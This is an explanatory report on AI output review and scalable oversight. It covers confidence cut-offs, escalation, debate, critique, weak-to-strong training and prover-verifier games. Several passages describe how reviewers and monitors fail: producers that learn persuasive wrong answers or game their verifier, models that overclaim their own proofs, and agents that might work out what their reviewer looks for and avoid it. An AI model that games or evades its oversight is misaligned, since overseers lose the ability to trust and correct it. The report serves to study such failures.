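The cost rule accepts only the 2% group, for a total cost of 2,600. A 5% limit on residual error would also allow the 11% group, because the 800 accepted outputs would contain 34 errors (4.3%), but the total cost would rise to 2,700. If misses had a lower assigned cost, the cost rule could accept more outputs than the error limit allows, so a team that cares about both total cost and residual error has to check each.

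The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the reviewer put the chance of error in the 11% group at 4%, the rule would accept all 200 outputs, even though the reviewer had ranked the three groups correctly.

### A learned rule for content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to decide which content moderation judgements to escalate. A language model judged whether posts and videos fell into categories such as hate or violence, and the classifier predicted whether each judgement was right. The classifier used the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The researchers left out signals from written reasoning because reasoning had inflated the model's confidence.

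The classifier was compared with simple scores, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. GPT-4o-mini judged 900 text cases and got 150 wrong. The gap score escalated 331 cases to a human, and the classifier escalated 148. The published accuracy figures imply that the gap score caught 117 errors and the classifier 105. With either method, about 6% of the cases not escalated were wrong, but the classifier needed fewer than half as many human checks because it raised 43 false alarms instead of 214.

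The reported drop in cost from $132 to $38 overstates the benefit. The cost formula adds an amount for every missed error and subtracts the same amount for every caught one, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a check at about 0.64 of the cost of a miss. Counting each miss and each check once at that ratio gives roughly $207 for the simple score, $118 for the classifier and $127 for accepting everything. The classifier is clearly better than the simple score, but it saves little compared with accepting everything.

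Results on videos were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the classifier cut escalations from 90 to 20 and the reported cost from $51 to $40. But judging by the accuracy figures, it caught only 8 of 45 errors, while the simple score caught 30. A rule that minimises cost can let most errors through when a miss costs little more than a check.

### Bounding the error with labelled cases

A cut-off that kept errors below 5% on a sample may have done so by luck. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use a standard statistical method to allow for this. They record the reviewer's verdict and uncertainty on cases with known answers. For every possible cut-off, they count the accepted verdicts and how many of them are wrong, then calculate the *Clopper–Pearson upper bound*, the true error rate at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time. They choose the most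 permissive cut-off for which this bound and the bounds at all stricter cut-offs are below the target.

If 12 of 400 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 3% and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 4.8%, which meets a target of 5%. With 13 wrong, the bound exceeds 5%. A reviewer with no observed errors needs at least 59 accepted verdicts to meet the same target.

This raises the standard in the earlier calculation. If a team has 1,000 labelled outputs, 200 of them wrong, and applies the bound to the outputs the reviewer accepts, the reviewer can miss 27 errors instead of 38. Its catch rate must reach 86.5%, and with s = 0.6 it must flag 84% of shared errors.

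The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the future ones to be independent draws from the same source. It also requires the cut-off to be chosen without using the data that tests it, because someone who tries many cut-offs on the same data may find one that passes by chance.

Badshah and colleagues tested four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on two models' answers to factual questions. Qwen3-8B served as both a judge and an answering model. When a judge was too uncertain, it searched the web and judged the answer again, with a second cut-off for uncertainty. If it was still too uncertain, it gave no verdict. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the share of wrong verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set.

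Even with help from web searches, no judge could accept more than 21% of its verdicts at a strict target of 5%, and in 25 of the 32 combinations the judge could accept 4% or less. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers without searching, at a much looser target of 20%, it could accept 59% of its verdicts on TriviaQA but only 5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Searching raised the HotpotQA figure to 74%. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence, but the same prompt without search results already gave 57%, so much of the gain came from changing the prompt.

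The researchers also didn't correct the main results for trying many pairs of cut-offs. A correction that makes the guarantee strictly valid reduced the share of accepted TriviaQA verdicts at a target of 10% from 63% to 1%. They consider this correction far too severe and expect the achievable share to be much closer to 63%.

Earlier work applied similar guarantees to judges that choose the better of two responses. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) passes uncertain cases to stronger models. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, it guaranteed over 80% agreement with people while judging almost 80% of cases. *SCOPE* (2026), by the same three researchers as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, bounds the share of wrong choices among the judgements that a judge accepts.

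### Wrong verdicts and wrong outputs

A verdict is wrong if the reviewer passes a wrong output or rejects a correct one. Only the first mistake harms the person using the accepted outputs, so a bound on wrong verdicts is not a bound on the residual error in those outputs.

Suppose a reviewer gives a confident verdict on 1,000 outputs and 50 of those verdicts are wrong, which meets a 5% error target. The table shows the residual error if all 50 mistakes came from passing wrong outputs.

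| Producer's wrong outputs | Outputs the reviewer passes | Wrong ones among them | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 850 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 800 | 250 | 50 | 20% |

If all 50 wrong verdicts were rejections of correct outputs, residual error would be zero. The gap between the wrong-verdict rate and residual error can be large when the producer is weak. Most verdicts are then correct rejections, which lower the wrong-verdict rate without making the accepted outputs any safer. A team that wants to bound residual error should apply the method only to the outputs the reviewer accepts and count how many are wrong.

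This kind of bound covers blind spots that the models share. They appear in the labelled data as wrong outputs that the reviewer confidently passed, and if there are too many, the cut-off becomes stricter or no cut-off qualifies. Nobody has to know which misconceptions the models share, but the labels must come from a source that doesn't share them. Badshah and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with a reference answer, so their guarantee depends on the accuracy of both the references and the comparison.

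The protection also holds only on average. Suppose 90% of the accepted outputs concern a topic where 2% are wrong, and the other 10% concern a topic where the models share a misconception and 30% are wrong. Residual error is 4.8%, within the limit. If the work later changes so that each topic makes up half of the accepted outputs, residual error rises to 16%, although neither model has changed.

### A cheap judge that escalates its doubtful cases

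*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a full escalation system with current models. JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It judged which of two responses was better, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities from the two orders. If the larger average was at least 0.9, the system accepted JEV's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing JEV's answer.

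The researchers chose the cut-off on 96 labelled pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. The system cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. It escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's errors.

Most of these pairs came from RewardBench. On JudgeBench, a harder set of problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the system escalated 65% of the pairs and saved only a third of the cost. Across the full benchmarks, JEV was wrong in 1.8% of its confident verdicts on RewardBench and 5.7% on JudgeBench, so the same cut-off would meet a 5% error limit on RewardBench but exceed it on JudgeBench.

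Li and colleagues then ran the system on two new sets of problems that JEV found difficult. For each set, they used 100 labelled pairs to choose a cut-off, allowing for sampling error. On the other 570 pairs, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while JEV alone scored 76.1%. It had to escalate 74% of the pairs but still saved a quarter of the cost. However, the goal was to match GPT-6, which was itself wrong on almost 10% of these pairs.

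JEV's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.73 on JudgeBench. On 200 general chatbot responses that the judges had to check for made-up claims without any reference, its AUROC was 0.498, which is chance level, so no confidence cut-off could have helped. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of these responses, close to guessing, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

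Poor labels may explain part of that failure. The chatbot responses came from HaluEval, and in a sample of its question-answering items, a human check found that the evidence didn't support the labels on 24 of the 26 items that JEV and GPT-6 had both "missed". Nobody checked the labels on the chatbot responses this way. Even so, the data don't support trusting these judges on the basis of their confidence.

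### Does a confident reviewer need a further check?

The claim that a confident reviewer needs no further check assumes that the reviewer can judge the items the producer gets wrong, that its confidence is informative on those items, that few shared errors come with high confidence, and that conditions have not changed since someone measured all this. There is a counterexample to each assumption.

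#### Ability on the producer's errors

High average accuracy doesn't show that a reviewer is right where the producer is wrong. A reviewer that answers 88% of 1,000 questions correctly is wrong on 120, and all 120 could be among the 200 that the producer gets wrong. JEV and GPT-6 both scored 92.5% on RewardBench. But on the JudgeBench items that six to nine of 13 other judges got wrong, Li and colleagues found that JEV's accuracy was 42 percentage points below GPT-6's. Bad labels don't explain JEV's weakness on JudgeBench, because a human check of the 69 pairs on which the two disagreed supported GPT-6's choice on 57 and JEV's on one.

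#### Informative confidence on those errors

A reviewer's confidence can work well on most material but fail on the kind of mistake the producer makes. RM-Bench, another test of judges, presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Among the verdicts JEV gave with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was. A producer that writes detailed but mistaken answers would trigger this weakness even if nobody intended it. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 reduced the error rate to 1.4% on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate, but the system would then have had to escalate 76% of those pairs.

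On pairs that tested whether an answer followed explicit formatting instructions, JEV's AUROC was only 0.57.

#### Few confident shared errors

In one example from Badshah and colleagues, the producer, Qwen3-8B, answered that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The reviewer, Qwen3-14B, agreed and called it "a well-documented fact". After searching the web, the reviewer correctly identified the actor as Johnny Depp.

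Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often judges make the same errors. They compared JEV with three inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 5,003 judgements that had human labels. On JEV's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated JEV's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same developers also repeated these errors. Passing JEV's uncertain cases to one of the three inexpensive models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible cut-offs, chosen using the human labels.

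Many of these judgements were ratings of qualities such as how good an essay was, and the judges may have used a different convention from the human raters. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be disagreements about how strictly to mark.

The results from Li and colleagues are similar for a stronger model. GPT-6 shared only 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench, so s was 0.2. But across three benchmarks, it could have corrected at most two of the roughly 51 verdicts that JEV gave with a confidence of 1 and that the official labels mark as wrong. JEV gave 2,332 verdicts at that confidence, and the two models were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. Faulty labels probably account for some of the 51, but a low s for all errors doesn't guarantee a low s for the confident ones.

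#### Unchanged conditions

Kotte set confidence cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate exceeded the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted outputs also exceeded the target. A method that adjusts the cut-off as results come in did no better at any setting tested. A monitor that received the correct answer to every case avoided these failures by certifying none of the 16, but a system with that much feedback isn't relying on confidence alone.

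A change in the mix of tasks can make a cut-off unreliable. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-6 for the escalated cases, their procedure chose a cut-off of 0.7. This worked on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 percentage points, because only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench. In simulations with about 100 labels, choosing the cut-off by observed accuracy alone lowered accuracy by more than two points in about 45% of draws. Allowing for sampling error reduced this to about 5% of draws, and setting a separate cut-off for each benchmark reduced it to less than 1%. These simulations drew the labelled pairs and the test pairs from the same pool, so they don't cover a new kind of work. Training the producer to satisfy the reviewer would also change the conditions under which the cut-off was chosen.

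*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small models under deliberate changes, such as new subjects and different lists of options. With cut-offs based on the model's highest probability, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 5 for a score that combined several signs of uncertainty. The paper states that no guarantee is possible for changes that the labelled data don't represent.

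Some changes are easy to notice. When the right answers became more or less common, a test that compared recent predictions with their usual frequencies detected 95% to 99% of the changes. But Saeed and colleagues also describe knowledge questions that resemble the original data, which the model answers wrongly with high confidence. Finding those errors takes labelled examples of the new work, because neither the model's confidence nor a check for unfamiliar inputs would reveal them.

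## Supervising a producer more able than its reviewer

Setting a confidence cut-off requires examples labelled by someone who knows the right answers. When the producer is more able than both the reviewer and the people in charge, nobody may be able to label them. The reviewer's confidence also becomes harder to use, because it may be low on almost everything the producer writes, or high on an answer that the reviewer only appears to understand.

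In an invented example, a strong producer gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. A weaker reviewer, answering alone, gets 400 wrong, including 45 of the producer's 50. As in the earlier example, the reviewer doubts 70% of its own wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The two models give different wrong answers on a third of the 45 questions they both get wrong.

| Method | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs flagged, of 950 | Residual error |
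|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Comparing answers | 20 | 355 | 4.8% |
| Reviewer's doubt | 32 | 308 | 2.7% |
| Reviewer's doubt, with perfect self-knowledge | 45 | 355 | 0.8% |

When the producer is more able than the reviewer, comparing their answers achieves almost nothing, because most mismatches are the reviewer's own mistakes. Flagging outputs when the reviewer is unsure still helps, but about nine in ten of those flags fall on correct outputs. A reviewer with perfect self-knowledge would bring residual error below 1%, but it would flag 40% of the work. Someone would then have to judge the flagged outputs, and the most able model available is the one that produced them.

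A weaker reviewer could still do well if checking work were much easier than producing it. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Qwen's developers, argues that for coding agents, reliably verifying that a program matches what the user intended is now harder than writing it. OpenAI's code review team holds that a few targeted checks can usually refute a bad change. These views can both be true, because one failing test is enough to refute a program, but passing a handful of tests doesn't establish that it does what the user wanted.

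The main proposals for scalable oversight try to give the weaker reviewer an easier question than whether the whole output is right. Researchers often test these proposals by *sandwiching*, an approach Ajeya Cotra described in 2021. They choose a task on which the model outperforms its supervisors but not the experts, then use the experts' answers to check whether the supervisors judged correctly.

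### Pointing out flaws

In *critique*, one model reads the producer's output and describes specific flaws. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then checks whether the flaws are real. William Saunders and others tested this on text summaries in 2022. Evaluators found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they were shown a model's critiques than they found unaided.

The critic describes the error, so the judge only has to recognise it rather than find it. This shifts much of the self-monitoring to the critic, which needs to separate its sound objections from its doubtful ones. The judge still has to notice when it can't follow an objection.

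When a judge has to act on the critic's explanation, it matters whether the critic found the real error. *FindTheFlaws* measures this by comparing a model's explanation with the error an expert marked. The table gives the best result Recchia and colleagues obtained on each task, which did not always come from the same model. F1 scores range from 0 to 1.

| Material | Sorting correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the expert's error |
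|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| University-level theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | not tested | 40% |

The last row is the hardest case for a judge because the argument's conclusion is true, so checking the conclusion doesn't reveal the mistake. Human programmers identified the error the expert had described in only 26% of these arguments, which suggests that the experts' descriptions were open to dispute.

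In medicine, human reviewers already did worse than the models. A single clinician scored 0.55 on sorting and identified 34% of the errors. The clinicians whose combined judgement supplied the answers would presumably have done better, but one doctor checking a frontier model's critique would often be less reliable than the critique itself.

Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a flawed solution and the correct one for each science question, then asked it to identify the first error. It agreed with the expert 79% of the time, ten percentage points above the best model working without the correct solution. Models can therefore recognise some errors only when they have the right answer, which a weaker reviewer usually lacks.

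Claude decided whether a model's description matched the expert's, so these scores may partly reflect a preference for certain ways of phrasing an error. People or models introduced many of the flaws on purpose, and a producer that has learned to satisfy a critic could make quite different errors.

### Arguing before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two models take opposing positions on a question and answer each other's arguments, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

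Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a long code change. The dispute starts with one model's claim that a function returns the wrong value, narrows to a single library call, and ends with a disagreement about which version of the library is running. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

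The judge's confidence then only has to be reliable on that last point. But debate training rewards the more defensible answer, which isn't always the more accurate one. Recchia and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word in a document. A model may have learned patterns that make one word the most likely, yet be unable to explain them to a judge. If another word is easier to argue for, the training could push the model towards it.

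#### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of debate in which no model has to defend a position it rejects. A strong model answers a problem and argues for its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge hears only the strong model's argument for its answer.

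The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The last column shows how much the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on right and on wrong answers) changed when the critic joined.

| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
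| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for Qwen3.5-122B from 14.0 points to 7.3, so the prompt's wording also affected the results. In the three successful pairings, the judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

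A larger lead over the judge in problem-solving ability did not always make a critic more helpful. Critiques from Qwen3.5-122B, which was 9 points better than its judge at solving the problems, helped, but those from Qwen3.5-35B, which was 13 points better than its judge, did not. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge took the critic's disagreement as evidence without testing it. Those judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had joined.

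So a weak judge has to recognise when an objection is beyond what it already knows and then check it, rather than ignore it or accept it on the critic's word. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both conditions before deployment. This requires problems with known answers, which is why they chose code and puzzles. Their five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

One critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate with less computation. Further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. This doesn't settle whether rebuttals would help in training, where a model might learn to make better arguments because an opponent will answer them.

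#### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge can also reach the right verdict because it already knew the answer, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before they read a debate. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to judge. People with lower confidence benefited more from reading the debates.

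Debate had mixed results for AI judges. In one set-up, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not significant at the 5% level. The two models started with nearly the same accuracy, so initial accuracy alone doesn't predict whether debate will help a judge. A judge that changes its answer too readily can abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

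#### Assigning probabilities to an argument's steps

A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into many difficult steps, so that the honest debater knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Beth Barnes described how it arose during experiments in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate protocol that changes the opponent's job. One model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into steps. Its opponent, the *estimator*, assigns each step a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a step and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

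In a simplified example with 20 steps, exactly one step is false and neither model can tell which. In the older form of debate, the honest opponent has to name the false step, and a guess is right one time in 20. In the new form, the estimator can give every step a probability of 95%. The prover can't gain by disputing any of these estimates, because a step it picks blindly is true 95% of the time. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives only 36%, too little to support the claim.

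The estimator therefore doesn't need to know which steps are true. It only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. This proposal uses a reviewer's uncertainty more directly than any of the others, and it calibrates that uncertainty against an opponent instead of an answer key. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort.

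Some sound arguments fail under this protocol. If all 20 steps are true but hard to confirm, an uncertain estimator may still give each one a 95% probability, and the argument fails. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it finds a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its steps. The protocol thus preserves the catch rate but produces more false alarms. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The guarantee also assumes idealised players, and training might not produce models that play this well.

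### How wide a gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model becomes more able. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model Elo ratings, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of G at the game and the overseen model a rating of H, then

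chance that the overseer wins = 1 / [1 + 10^((H − G)/400)].

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, it falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

A model's skill at a particular oversight game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted a line relating the two, using Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model's rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

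| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a simulated AI contained | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it was barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better at debate on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On backdoor code, general ability helped the overseen model more than the overseer, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

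Oversight can be done in stages, which Engels and colleagues call *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only 51% of the time. Adding stages therefore helps only in games where the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent.

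The calculation treats the stages as independent. If all the models learned the same misconception, a mistake made at one stage would probably go uncaught at the next. The experiments also used models, such as GPT-4o, that are now much less capable than the best ones, and they required the overseer to give a verdict every time. An overseer that could escalate cases it was unsure of might do better, but only if another reviewer were available to take them.

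### Learning from a weaker teacher

Collin Burns and others at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023. They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on the true labels to see how well it could do.

The usual measure is how much of the gap between the weak teacher and this copy the student closes:

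performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on true labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

A student model can outdo the teacher model that labels its training examples because pre-training has already taught it much of what it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Whether it outdoes the teacher depends on the pattern of the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher labels 80% of examples correctly. If its errors are random, most labels for each kind of example are still right, and a student that learns the general pattern could in principle get everything right. If the teacher instead mislabels the same kinds of examples every time, a student that learns the teacher's pattern faithfully will also get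 that 20% wrong.

The teacher's confidence can help with scattered errors. Developers could discard the teacher's low-confidence labels or give them less weight. This doesn't remove confident labels that are wrong because of a misconception, and it may also discard most of the hard examples.

Burns and others instead added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confident predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher. With this term, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

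The method makes supervision depend on how well the more able model's confidence matches its accuracy. When this model, the student, confidently disagrees with the teacher, it may be right or it may have learned something false, and the teacher's labels can't settle which. Researchers can tell in an experiment because they have the true labels, which they would lack in the situation the method is meant for. Goel and colleagues found that students gain less from similar teachers, which suggests a further limit.

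### Writing answers that a weaker model can check

*Prover-verifier training* changes how the producer writes, whereas the proposals so far mostly help the reviewer with whatever the producer writes. Cem Anil and others described it in 2021 as a game between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The game should let a prover convince the verifier of any right answer and prevent every prover from convincing it of a wrong one.

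In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others at OpenAI applied prover-verifier games to language models, using school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a "helpful" prover for right solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be right, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it rated the same way. They retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check, although it solved slightly fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness.

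The sneaky prover is trained to find wrong solutions that the verifier confidently accepts, so that the next round of training can correct those mistakes. This directly addresses the danger that a reviewer is confident but wrong. However, rewarding the two provers differently requires knowing which solutions are wrong, which is possible in school mathematics because the problems come with correct answers.

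#### Checking the verifier's criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to look up. It shows what it takes to train a producer and its verifier together with few human labels, though the verifier is not weaker than the producer.

Experts graded a sample of proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound but with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its grade, receiving a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's grade.

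This let the verifier earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing problems that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the grade, and they made its score part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that this particular meta-verifier scores highly.

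The producer then learned to write proofs that the verifier graded highly. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding accurate self-assessment. If the output has the right format, the reward is

0.76 × verifier's grade + 0.24 × (1 − gap between the two grades) × quality of the self-assessment.

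The gap is the difference between the grade the producer gives itself and the verifier's grade. The table applies the formula, assuming the highest quality score.

| Verifier's grade | Producer's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The producer scores higher by admitting a flaw in its proof when the verifier finds that flaw. If the verifier misses it, a producer that correctly grades its own proof as 0 gets 0.76, while one that claims the proof is complete can get 1. The training therefore teaches the producer to predict the verifier's grade, which is the same as judging its own proof correctly only when the verifier is right.

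As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none, they labelled the proof "correct". In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

Running the verifier repeatedly works well for errors it sometimes detects. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But every run will miss a flaw that the verifier can't detect, and the procedure will then label the proof correct and train the next verifier to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which is some reassurance for the kinds of proof the experts checked.

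The final results are better evidence because human experts graded them. With many attempts and repeated checking, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps. So after suitable training, a model's confidence in its own proofs can be highly informative in competition mathematics. But the three contests contained only 24 problems, and errors are easier to demonstrate in a proof than in a policy report or a research plan.

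### When the reviewer's approval becomes the reward

A reviewer can filter finished outputs or provide the reward that trains the producer. A catch rate measured in filtering doesn't carry over to training, because training changes which errors the producer makes.

In this example, whose numbers are again invented, the producer writes three types of answer to a hard problem. The reviewer approves 90% of the right answers, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasively wrong ones. Each round of training makes a type of answer more common in proportion to how often the reviewer approves it, which is simpler than real training.

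| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10% | 40% | 47% |
| Plainly wrong answers | 80% | 18% | 1% |
| Persuasively wrong answers | 10% | 42% | 52% |
| Answers the reviewer approves | 23% | 77% | 92% |
| Catch rate | 85% | 32% | 7% |
| Residual error | 60% | 53% | 54% |

The reviewer hasn't changed, but its catch rate falls from 85% to 7% because training has removed the errors it could catch, leaving the ones it couldn't. The approval rate rises to 92%, which would look like success to anyone without the right answers.

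The producer improves at first, from 10% right answers to 47%. But the reviewer approves persuasive wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so further training favours the wrong ones. After 20 rounds, only about a quarter of the answers would be right. If the reviewer had approved 80% of the persuasive errors instead of 95%, right answers would eventually have replaced them. The result of training therefore depends on how often the reviewer approves the most convincing errors, which is hard to tell from its average catch rate.

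A stricter cut-off does not reliably fix the problem. If the reward is the reviewer's confidence, training pushes the producer towards whatever output the reviewer is most sure is correct, even when the reviewer is wrong. Elasky and colleagues also point out that a false alarm withholds reward from good work, while a missed error reinforces flawed reasoning.

#### Separate reviewers for training and use

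*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz and colleagues on OpenAI's code review team, argues that the model that supplies the training reward should not be the reviewer that engineers use. During training, the team wants to catch as many errors as possible and accepts extra false alarms, and the checker can use information about the task that a deployed reviewer wouldn't have. But engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

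The deployed reviewer therefore reports a possible bug only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. With p as the probability that the finding is correct, the expected value of a comment is

p × cost saved − cost of a human check − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

If fixing a bug saves 10 units, checking a comment uses 1 and a false alarm wastes another 2, a comment is worthwhile when the probability that the bug is real is above 25%. A reviewer that followed this rule would not mention a bug it considered 20% likely. A review without comments can therefore mean that the reviewer had doubts below the threshold, so a supervisor who wanted to rely on the reviewer's confidence would need its probabilities as well as its comments.

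The coding agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model, given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues expect both to become more able together, and they watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare the reviewer's comments on the agent's code with its comments on human code. Authors changed their code after 46% of the comments on agent code and 53% of the comments on human code, and the team concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective.

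The share of useful comments might hardly change even if the agent's remaining bugs were increasingly ones that the reviewer couldn't recognise. A controlled test is a little less reassuring. When the researchers reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its catch rate dropped faster on the agent's code than on human code. The test covered only bugs that somebody had already found.

OpenAI has since given this kind of reviewer more authority. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted environment, a decision users previously had to make. Approval takes effect immediately, without an engineer reading it first. A sufficiently capable producer might also work out what its reviewer looks for and avoid it. A catch rate measured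 on honest mistakes would then overstate how often the reviewer catches problems.

Developers can limit the problem in several ways. They can keep one reviewer out of training and use it only for measurement, so that the producer gets no reward for exploiting its mistakes. They can retrain the reviewer on the producer's latest outputs, as DeepSeek did. They can also mix in tasks with known answers and remeasure the catch rate after each round. None of this fully replaces labels for the hardest work, because a held-out reviewer may share the training reviewer's blind spots and the tasks with known answers may be easier than that work.

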